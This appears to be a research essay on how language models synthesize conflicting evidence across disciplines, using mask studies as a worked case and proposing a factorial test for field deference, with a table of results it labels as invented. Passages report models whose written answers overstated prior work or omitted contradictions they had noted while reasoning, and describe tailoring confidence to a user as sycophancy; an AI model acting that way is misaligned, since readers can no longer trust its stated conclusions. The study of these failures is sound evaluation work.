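OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents that contain some norms of this kind. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists rules including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty". Under the first, models should describe the significant views on a question and give each attention in proportion to the evidence for it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

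The 2025 text also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score gives the same order. But the ranking alone doesn't determine how confident a model should sound. If the five outcomes were worth 1, 0.9, 0, −0.9 and −1, a model that was 60% sure would score 0.20 on average with a confident answer and 0.18 with a hedged one, so it would do best to sound certain.

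Both rules are also easy to override. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users and developers can change the defaults at the two lowest levels of authority, and thezvi's list puts objectivity at one and uncertainty at the other. OpenAI defends this freedom in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, saying it does not want to decide for everyone what is good for society. The same freedom means a developer could tell a model to answer only from trials and leave out caveats.

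In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where that puts Claude "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They ask for balance on questions where informed people disagree because of values or ambiguous evidence, but add that "none of this licenses false balance".

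A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second is ideological neutrality.

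| | OpenAI | Anthropic | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Express it | Match confidence to evidence | Acknowledge it |
| Contested questions | Attention in proportion to evidence | Balance if the evidence is ambiguous, plain statement if it is clear | No partisan or ideological slant |
| Official bodies | No special status, but a preference for reliable sources | Claude may depart from them | No rule |
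| Disputes between fields | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All three call for truthful answers and honesty about uncertainty, but they could conflict when a model has to decide what is reliable. On glyphosate, a model that relied on official bodies would find that IARC and EPA disagree. Anthropic's rule lets Claude disagree with either if it has good reasons, but gives no method for assessing them. Under the order, a model would have to acknowledge the contradiction, but an agency that thought the answer was too favorable to IARC could still object that it wasn't objective.

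Calling a synthesis "objective" also obscures the choice of whether to take a position. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that declining to take one favours whichever side is already stronger. Similarly, if a model answers that science has not settled whether masks help, most people will keep doing what they did before, which in most places now means not wearing a mask.

### A procedure for synthesis

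A model needs steps that people from different fields could accept before they know the result. These seven are one proposal:

1. Fix the question. State who would do what, compared with what, for which outcome and over what period. Otherwise a model can answer the version with the most papers when the user meant another.
2. Check which findings are comparable, since an average of different quantities describes nothing.
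3. Group reports by study, so that a trial with four papers doesn't count four times, and allow for any bias that separate studies share.
4. Judge each study by the standards of its own method. For a trial, ask whether staff could foresee who would get the treatment. For interviews, ask whether the accounts are rich and the interviewers took care not to steer them. Interviews have no control group, and marking them down for that reveals nothing about how well anyone did them.
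5. Ask how well that method can answer this question. Excellent interviews cannot measure a fall in infections. A model that merges this step with the previous one may dismiss good work as weak, or treat it as decisive on a question it never addressed.
6. Combine the findings, giving each a Bayes factor that allows for possible bias. Evidence about mechanisms belongs here too, as evidential pluralists recommend.
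7. Report the conclusion, how sure it is and what would change it. A reader who disagrees can then see which estimate to dispute.

The fourth and fifth steps matter most when fields disagree. Researchers in each field set the standards for their own kind of work, but they don't decide alone which kind of work a question needs.

### Do masks prevent respiratory infections?

In January 2023 Tom Jefferson, Liz Dooley and colleagues updated a Cochrane review, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*. Many commentators took it as proof that masks don't work, and Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence they made any difference. In March Karla Soares-Weiser, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, called the commentators' interpretation "inaccurate and misleading". She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses,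 and the results were inconclusive. It could not establish whether wearing a mask lowers a person's risk.

"Do masks work?" is at least three questions. A health ministry wants to know what happens if it promotes masks. A commuter wants to know whether wearing one lowers their own risk. Someone with a cough wants to know whether wearing a mask protects other people.

The trials mostly answer the ministry's question. In nine of them, people in the community who were assigned to masks had 0.95 times the risk of flu-like or Covid-like illness (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.09). In six trials with laboratory tests, the ratio was 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42). The review rated both results as moderate certainty and concluded that masks probably make little or no difference. Soares-Weiser's "inconclusive" fits the second interval better, which ranges from a 28% fall in infections to a 42% rise.

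The largest trial took place in 600 Bangladeshi villages. Jason Abaluck and colleagues (2022) handed out free masks and promoted them in half of them, which raised the share of people wearing one properly from 13% to 42%. The rate of symptomatic infections confirmed by a blood test was 0.91 times the rate in the other villages (0.82 to 1.00). Judged as a trial, it is weakened by how people were enrolled. Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht (2022) found that staff, who knew which villages had masks, had enrolled noticeably more people there. The two groups differed by only 20 confirmed cases, and the rate was lower in the mask villages largely because their cases were divided by more people. Both papers cover the same villages, so they count as one study.

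To use these results for the commuter's question, suppose that being a mask wearer cuts a person's risk by a share *e*. If a share *m*₀ of people wear masks without the programme and *m*₁ wear them with it, then:

expected risk ratio = (1 − *e* × *m*₁) / (1 − *e* × *m*₀)

With the Bangladeshi figures and *e* = 0.3, the ratio is 0.873/0.960, or 0.91. A mask that prevented 30% of infections among its wearers would therefore show up as a 9% reduction in infections in such a trial. The next table assumes that all nine trials in the first pooled estimate raised mask use as much as the Bangladeshi trial did. The Bayes factor compares each level of protection with no protection, given the pooled result of 0.95.

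| Protection for a wearer | Risk ratio a trial should find | Bayes factor from the pooled trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.84 | About 1/4 |
| 66% | 0.79 | About 1/34 |

The pooled trials hardly distinguish a mask that cuts its wearer's risk by 30% from one that does nothing, but they are strong evidence against a 66% reduction. These numbers are rough because mask use varied considerably between the trials. If other trials achieved a larger difference in use, their results would be stronger evidence against masks than the table suggests.

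The 66% comes from a study in California. Kristin Andrejko and colleagues (2022) asked people who had tested positive or negative for the coronavirus how often they had worn a mask in indoor public places. Those who said they always wore a surgical mask had 0.34 times the odds of infection of those who wore none, and those who said they always wore an N95 or similar respirator had 0.17 times the odds. But people who always wear masks may be careful in other ways. If they also had half as many risky contacts, their odds of infection would have been about half as high even if masks did nothing. The study bears on the commuter's question more directly than the trials do, but its estimate of the benefit is probably too high.

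Laboratory studies show that masks block particles. William Lindsley and colleagues (2021) tested face coverings with a machine that simulated coughs. An N95 respirator blocked 99% of the particles, a surgical mask 59% and a three-layer cloth mask 51%. The measurements are good by the standards of aerosol science, but they don't translate directly into infections. In the simplest model of infection, the probability of catching the virus after inhaling an average of *d* infectious doses is 1 − e⁻ᵈ. Blocking 59% of the particles cuts the risk by 58% if *d* is 0.1, but by only 12% if *d* is 5. The same mask could therefore help a lot on a short bus ride but very little during a night on a crowded ward.

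This experiment measured what got out of a mask, so it concerns how well a mask on someone with a cough protects other people. A trial that assigns individuals to masks, as a Danish one did in 2020, can measure only how well a mask protects its wearer, because the people around the wearer are not in the trial. The two findings could not contradict each other, since they concern protection for different people.

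Qualitative research helps explain why people assigned to masks often don't wear them. Catherine Houghton, Pauline Meskell and colleagues (2020) analysed 20 qualitative studies of health workers dealing with infections such as SARS and tuberculosis. The workers found masks uncomfortable and worried that masks made patients feel frightened, isolated or stigmatized. They also noticed whether colleagues and managers took the equipment seriously. These studies don't show how well masks filter, and they are only partly relevant to villagers or commuters. But they suggest that a programme's effect depends on comfort and workplace habits as well as on the mask, so a ministry could get a better result than past trials did by making masks more comfortable and changing workplace habits.

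A later Norwegian trial provides a check on the conclusion. Runar Solberg and colleagues (2024) asked half of 4,647 adults to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks. Of those asked to wear masks, 8.9% reported respiratory symptoms, compared with 12.2% of the others. However, participants assessed their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, and the trial found no clear difference in confirmed Covid infections. The results make it slightly more likely that masks benefit the wearer, but don't show by how much.

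### A poor answer and a good one

Here is a poor answer to the question "Do masks work?":

> A Cochrane review, the gold standard of medical evidence, found that masks make little or no difference, while other studies suggest that they help. Experts disagree, so it is best to follow your local health authority's advice.

Each sentence is defensible, but the answer presents a finding about programmes as one about masks, gives it priority because of its publisher, and contrasts it with unnamed "other studies". The user can't tell how large the disagreement is or what it is about. An answer that presented 59% filtration as 59% fewer infections would be just as poor.

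A better answer to the same question is:

> Wearing a mask in crowded indoor places probably lowers your own risk of infection somewhat, but nobody knows by how much. Trials suggest that ordinary masks are unlikely to reduce the risk by as much as two-thirds. N95 respirators filter much better than surgical masks, though trials haven't clearly shown that they prevent more infections. Campaigns to promote masks have had small effects or none that researchers could detect, partly because many people didn't wear them. A large trial with laboratory tests, in which most people kept their masks on, could change this answer.

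It is twice as long as the poor answer but still short enough to read on a phone. It gives a clear direction, separates the commuter's question from the ministry's and includes the evidence that would change its conclusion. "Probably" reflects a judgement that the filtration results and the observational studies together provide some evidence, even after allowing for bias. A reader who thinks bias explains all of the Californian result could reasonably be less sure.

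### Judging first and writing afterwards

A model might go through all seven steps correctly and still write the poor answer. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found such a gap between models' judgments and their written answers. Six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic were given questions from 40 papers newly accepted at a conference on language models, all published after the models' training. The systems searched the earlier literature and wrote answers about whether anyone had studied each question. In a separate session, they gave a yes or no and a probability.

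GPT-6-Astra judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six systems had a gap of this kind, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. GPT-6-Astra usually acknowledged that a question was open, then described related papers as having mostly answered it. When it and two other systems checked the cited papers one at a time, they rejected most of their own overstatements. Across 22 models given identical papers, the more capable ones were better at judging whether a question had been studied but had larger gaps, so better models may not solve the problem by themselves.

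Zyskind then built each answer from a template. Each answer began with the separate judgement, then used the model's own check of the closest paper to explain what that paper left unanswered, and listed the other papers as related work.

| How the answer was written | GPT-6-Astra, own search | Six systems, same papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 8% | 52% |
| Judgement stated first, rest written freely | – | 63% |
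| Template built from separate checks | 95% | 92% |

Asking the models for their judgement first helped much less than the template did, because they then described earlier work in a way that blurred that judgement. A synthesis on masks could fail in the same way if it began with "probably helps somewhat" and then spent four paragraphs on the Cochrane review.

A template that prints a model's judgement almost always makes it clear, so the 95% is nearly guaranteed once the model has made a judgement. The more informative result is that the judgement was usually right but didn't come through in ordinary writing. The template makes wrong judgements just as clear. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 reached only 85% and 82%, exactly the shares of questions they had judged to be open.

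It is easier to tell whether anyone has studied a question than to work out what conflicting studies imply. A template for synthesis should include a probability, because a yes or no would hide the difference between 55% and 95% confidence. When reviewing studies of masks, for example, the model could record what each study measured, how sound it is and how far it should move the conclusion, then set its overall confidence before writing any prose. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on conflicting findings.

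### Costs

The checks take work, and shortcuts can undo their benefit. Zyskind compared checks that used only abstracts with checks that used full texts on 60 questions, half of which earlier papers had answered. GPT-6-Astra's corrected answers kept the paper that answered the question 73% of the time with abstracts and 100% of the time with full texts. Adding instructions can also do harm. In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, detailed checklists made some models discount sound statistics, so a prompt with seven steps could make a model doubt sound and unsound findings alike.

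Clearer answers do not always change what readers do. Zyskind used other language models as stand-ins for researchers and asked whether they would pursue each project. Before the correction, two of these models recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work after 84% of the unclear answers and 23% of the clear ones. After the correction, their overall rate barely changed, from 52% to 49%, although the rate for another pair fell by 31 points. How human readers would respond is unknown.

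Readers also want different things. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, describe a trade-off between error and ignorance, in which a cautious answer contains fewer false claims but leaves out more true ones. They studied prompts that people share online to get better sources, more viewpoints or less hedging, and found that users had no reliable way to specify such preferences or check whether a model had followed them. Under the procedure, a preference could reasonably determine an answer's length, its technical detail and how much doubtful evidence it mentions, but it should not change the probability. A model that uses the same studies to give 90% to a user who dislikes hedging and 60% to another user is being sycophantic.

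Citing a source at every step of a synthesis is risky because it may persuade readers who have checked none of the sources. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised people's trust even when the citations were random.

Some readers need to make a decision, and "probably, somewhat" isn't enough to base one on. The model can help them by also considering what is at stake. Someone visiting a frail relative loses almost nothing by wearing a mask, so even a 40% chance that it helps is reason enough to wear one. A government that plans to fine people for not wearing masks should want a higher probability and evidence about the policy itself. The model can simply recommend that the visitor wear a mask, as long as it doesn't raise its stated confidence in masks to make the advice sound firmer.

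## How to test a model on conflicts between fields

Anyone relying on a model's synthesis needs to know how well the model handles conflicting evidence from different fields. Several recent evaluations come close to measuring this, and their weaknesses show what a better test would need.

### The closest evaluations

For *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026) collected 1,893 documents about AI and work. Four-fifths were news, media and blog articles, and the rest were research papers, industry reports and policy briefs. They had four AI systems each carry out the stages of a review: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads. Experts assessed the systems' work on 244 of the documents.

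| Stage | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Decide which documents are relevant | Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate, at 82.8% |
| Extraction | Record titles, authors and other details | Over 90% correct for titles and publishers, much worse for authors and references |
| Analysis | Summarize each document's methods, findings and limits | About 4 out of 5 for methods and findings, 2.9 to 3.5 for future directions |
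| Synthesis | Combine all four kinds of source | No scores published |

Shafqat and colleagues conclude that performance declined most in interpretive analysis and in synthesis across sources. But they only describe the synthesis results, saying for example that GPT-5 and NotebookLM wrote the most detailed accounts, and they did not measure how closely the two raters agreed. All four systems acknowledged contradictions between sources, but the prompt had asked for the five biggest contradictions, so the study doesn't show whether a model would mention a conflict unprompted. The study also compares kinds of publication rather than disciplines, so an economist's paper and a psychologist's would both count as research papers.

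A good test would include findings that only appear to conflict, because otherwise a model that treated every difference as a conflict would score well. Shafqat and colleagues give a suitable example. The consultancy McKinsey projected in 2024 that AI could automate up to 30% of work hours by 2030, while a Danish study of about 25,000 workers found no significant change in hours or wages during the first year of using chatbots. Shafqat and colleagues point out that the two don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods.

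*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for syntheses of research on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. NotebookLM and two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, received the same 102 articles and wrote about each of ten set themes. Two experts scored each text from 1 to 5 on five criteria without knowing which tool had written it. Average scores ranged from 3.6 to 4.3 for accuracy and from 2.3 to 4.2 for insight, depending on the expert and the tool.

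Some of the errors would matter even more in a dispute between fields. The term "Spanish plume" has different meanings in different articles. In the original 1968 definition it is warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles describe the plume itself as moist, and one of the syntheses repeated this. All three tools also overstated the level of agreement in the literature. One wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

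The prompt may partly explain the low scores for insight, since it penalized unsupported statements and included no request for interpretation. Each tool also produced only one synthesis, so some of the differences between tools could be due to chance.

Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *IDRBench*, tested models on ideas that cross disciplines. They identified 335 papers that each combine work from different disciplines, usually two. In one task, a model receives two earlier papers and decides whether combining them would make a promising project. Pairs that researchers really did combine count as right, and random pairs from different disciplines, ten times as numerous, count as wrong. Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, did best, with a score of 0.86 out of 1. (The score averages F1 for "yes" and F1 for "no".)

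IDRBench illustrates how hard it is to write an answer key for questions about conflicts between fields. It doesn't test conflicts itself, because project ideas can't contradict each other as findings can. When people checked 70 of the random pairs, they judged 5.8% promising. Someone who accepted that share of the random pairs and all the real ones would score only about 0.87. Qwen2.5's score may therefore have been close to the highest that good judgement could earn, although a sample of 70 gives only a rough figure.

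Other recent tests also stop short of conflicts between disciplines:

- *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports a gap of 6.6 percentage points between questions within one discipline and questions that span biology, chemistry and materials science, with models doing worse on the latter. It tests reasoning across disciplines, not disagreement between them.
- Xie, Su and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSyn*, turned 422 published meta-analyses into test questions and labelled each conclusion positive, negative or mixed. "Mixed" covers both conflicting results and null results, so a model that mistook a conflict for evidence of no effect could still match the label.
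- Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models documents that contradicted what the models already knew about psychology, economics or health. In the multiple-choice version, only about a third of responses mentioned the contradiction. Models followed the false documents most often in psychology and flagged them least often there, but each field had its own questions, so the field's name may have had nothing to do with it.

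Luo and colleagues also found that Gemini and two open models often noted the contradiction while reasoning but left it out of the answer, so a test has to score what the user reads.

### Scoring without an agreed answer

Real disputes between fields seldom have an answer that everyone accepts, so it is not obvious what to score a model against. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to organize the long debate over why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. It reports that complete consensus was hard to reach even among its own authors. MedEvidence avoids the lack of an agreed answer by adopting Cochrane's conclusions, and EDB-Bio does so by hiding the result of one experiment. But Cochrane applies the standards of one field, and few disputes between fields depend on a single experiment. Test designers have four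 main substitutes for an agreed answer.

Testers can use disputes that scientists have since resolved, such as the date of the human–ape split, and give the model only the evidence from before the resolution. But the model's training data probably includes how the dispute ended. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge does not work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. Restricting the model's searches to older pages doesn't solve the problem either. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions each and found pervasive leakage of later information.

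Testing a model on disputes resolved after its training would rule out memorized answers, but few such disputes exist. A lower score on these than on older disputes would not prove that the model had memorized the older answers, because models also have less information about recent subjects in general, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out.

The choice of disputes can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) mentions the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If that question appears in a set of questions resolved by early 2024, the answer has to be yes. Famous scientific disputes have a similar bias. People tend to remember those where the established view lost, so a model that always backed the challenger would do well on them.

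In a simulated world, the designers invent the facts and write the documents, so they know the truth and the model can't have learned it in training. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) used 1,000 such worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. But the designers' choices determine which habits succeed. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), several independent articles support each true claim, while a planted false claim typically appears in only one. A model that counted articles would do well there but fail when a large field repeats one mistake. If designers make sociology reliable, a model's preference for sociology shows only that it learned their rule. *SynthWorlds* (2025) compares performance on matching tasks with real and invented names. Researchers could do the same with real and invented disciplines to measure the effect of what a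 model learned about the real ones in training.

Another substitute is a panel with members from every field involved, but experts can differ so consistently that their average rating represents none of them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on AI responses about mental health, one expert gave 170 responses a 4 for how well they set boundaries, and another gave 163 of them a 2. The two experts in the Spanish plume study gave identical ratings 24% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected if both had chosen at random, and they ranked the tools differently.

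It is unclear how much of the disagreement between raters comes from training in different disciplines. In *KRISTEVA* (2025), a test of literary close reading, agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.644 between two raters from Classics and 0.523 between raters from Classics and English, but there were only three raters. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) found no significant link between raters' area of study and their scores. Panels are probably more dependable on narrower questions, such as whether an answer describes a field's position in terms its members would accept.

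Consistency tests work even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) explains that if two questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must be related too. Swapping the order of two papers doesn't change the evidence, so it shouldn't change the model's conclusion. If a model gives a 70% chance that later school starts raise marks and a 50% chance that they do not, at least one of those estimates must be wrong. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, for example by answering 50% to every question.

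### A factorial test

A consistency test suits field deference best, because researchers can change the discipline named in a prompt while keeping the study the same. Nobody seems to have run such a test. The factorial test below varies the discipline and four other features of the evidence in every combination. Pradhan and Goley also used a factorial design for their analyst's messages.

Researchers first write 100 scenarios about invented programmes, so that the model has no results to remember. Each scenario poses a question that both economists and sociologists study, such as whether a reading scheme raises exam marks after a year. One study finds a gain of 4 marks and another finds no change. Both measure the same outcome over the same period, with the same kind of pupils, sample size and margin of error, so their findings are comparable.

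The comparison study is always a cohort study by public health researchers. The other, called the focal study here, comes in different versions.

| Feature | Versions | What changes in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline | Economics, sociology, none | "A team of economists", "a team of sociologists" or "a research team" |
| Design | Trial, cohort, not stated | A lottery chose the schools, the schools chose for themselves, or the summary doesn't say |
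| Reports | One, three | The main report alone, or with reports on the same pupils' attendance and homework |
| Order | First, last | The focal study's reports come before or after the comparison study |
| Result | Gain, no change | The focal study finds the gain, or the comparison study does |

The last row is a control. The right answer to 69% of Tang and Lin's questions was "yes", which would favour a model that tends to say yes. Here, a preference for good news would help the focal study in half the prompts and hurt it in the other half.

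The extra reports share a study number with the main one and contain nothing new about marks. Krishna and colleagues note that Cochrane's handbook tells reviewers to keep the useful information from each report of a study, so giving the study more weight could be reasonable if the extra reports contained relevant results.

Four separate documents could appear in 24 orders, but keeping the focal study's reports together limits the number to two. *What Gets Cited* (2026) avoided having so many orders by giving models only two sources at a time.

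Combining the features gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 versions of each scenario, or 7,200 prompts for 100 scenarios. Each model answers every prompt three times, each time in a fresh session, for a total of 21,600 answers per model.

In each answer, the model estimates the programme's effect in marks and then writes a short paragraph for a head teacher. The Source Preference Index measures how much weight the estimate gives the focal study, from 0 if the estimate equals the comparison study's result to 1 if it equals the focal study's. If the focal study found a gain of 4 marks, the comparison study found no change, and the model estimates 3, the weight is 0.75. If the two results are swapped, the same estimate gives a weight of 0.25. Raters check whether the paragraph mentions the disagreement and attributes it to the studies' methods, without knowing the discipline condition. In a separate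 session, the model identifies each study's design and which reports belong together, so that researchers can distinguish misreading from poor weighing.

The number of scenarios matters more than the number of answers. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (2026) separates the features that researchers fix from those they sample at random, and only the sampled ones support a claim about new cases. In this test the scenarios are sampled and the two disciplines are fixed, so the results could extend to similar questions about economics and sociology but not to physics or anthropology. If the gap between the two disciplines varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.15, 100 scenarios are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.03.

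### Separating deference from a response to design

The following results are invented. They show the average weight that three models might give the focal study. The averages exclude the version that names no discipline.

| Design of the focal study | Model A: economics | Model A: sociology | Model B: economics | Model B: sociology | Model C: economics | Model C: sociology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
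| Not stated | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Cohort | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trial | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

When the summary doesn't state the design, all three models give economists 0.10 more weight than sociologists. Model A's difference would be justified if half of economists' studies on such questions were trials and only a quarter of sociologists' were. The right weights would then be 0.70 and 0.60, the averages of its weights for trials and cohorts in those proportions. Model A gives the two disciplines equal weight once the design is stated, so it was using the discipline's name as a clue to the method.

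Model B shows field deference because it still gives economists 0.10 more weight when told the study design. Model C gives both fields' cohort studies the same weight, but it adds only 0.20 when sociologists randomize, compared with 0.40 for economists. Both models have an average gap of 0.10 across the three rows, so reporting only the average would hide the difference between them.

What separates the models is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. For the two rows where the design is stated, it appears as *d* in this equation:

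weight = *a* + *b* × economics + *c* × trial + *d* × economics × trial

"Economics" is 1 for economists and 0 for sociologists, and "trial" is 1 for a trial and 0 for a cohort. The coefficient *c* is the model's response to design when the findings come from sociologists. The coefficient *b* is deference to economists that applies equally to both designs, and *d* is the extra credit for randomizing that only economists receive. Model A has *b* = *d* = 0, Model B has *b* = 0.10 and *d* = 0, and Model C has *b* = 0 and *d* = 0.20.

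Researchers should decide before the test how large a difference counts as a fault. A limit of 0.05 would be worth 0.2 marks in these scenarios. With that limit, a model would be at fault if:

- its weights for the two disciplines differ by more than 0.05 when the design is stated;
- it gives a trial no more weight than a cohort study with an obvious risk of confounding;
- two more reports of the same study raise that study's weight by more than 0.05;
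- reversing the order changes the weight by more than 0.05;
- its paragraph hides the disagreement, or explains it by discipline when the designs differ.

For a pass, the whole confidence interval for the gap should lie between −0.05 and 0.05. A gap that isn't statistically significant is not enough, because a small test could miss a large gap.

### How the test could mislead

A discipline's name may carry information about a study's quality even when the study's design is stated. Suppose 10% of economists' trials and 20% of sociologists' trials had a hidden flaw that made them worthless. A reader who gives a sound trial a weight of 0.90 should then give economists' trials 0.81 and sociologists' trials 0.72. The test would wrongly count this fair gap of 0.09 as a fault.

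Another version of the prompts could help show whether a model uses the discipline's name as a clue to hidden flaws. Both summaries would state that an independent team had checked the data, the code and a plan registered in advance. If the model had been using the name this way, the gap in how it weighs the two findings should shrink. If the gap stayed the same, it would be much harder to defend.

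A model might also treat a summary as implausible if its training data rarely described that combination, such as sociologists running lotteries. Its results would then resemble Model C's. Before the test, people from both disciplines should rate how believable each summary is, and researchers should drop scenarios where the ratings differ much by discipline. Researchers should also report the spread across scenarios, because the average gap can be near zero even when a model gives more weight to economists on wages and to sociologists on family life.

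A model could pass this test and still discount a discipline's findings in real papers. The test changes only a few words, but a real paper's field is also clear from its vocabulary, references and journal name. Researchers could rewrite the summaries in each discipline's usual style and have specialists from both check that the meaning stayed the same. Any difference in how the model weighs the two versions could then come from the style as well as the field, but comparing it with the difference for the plain summaries would show how much the style added.

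Adding rows to the table also isn't enough to test conflicts that involve interviews or theories. Interviews and trials can establish different things, so there is no reason to expect a model to give them the same weight, and many interview findings contain no number from which to calculate a weight. A panel from the fields involved would have to judge the written answers on these conflicts, starting with whether the model correctly identified which part of the question each finding could address.
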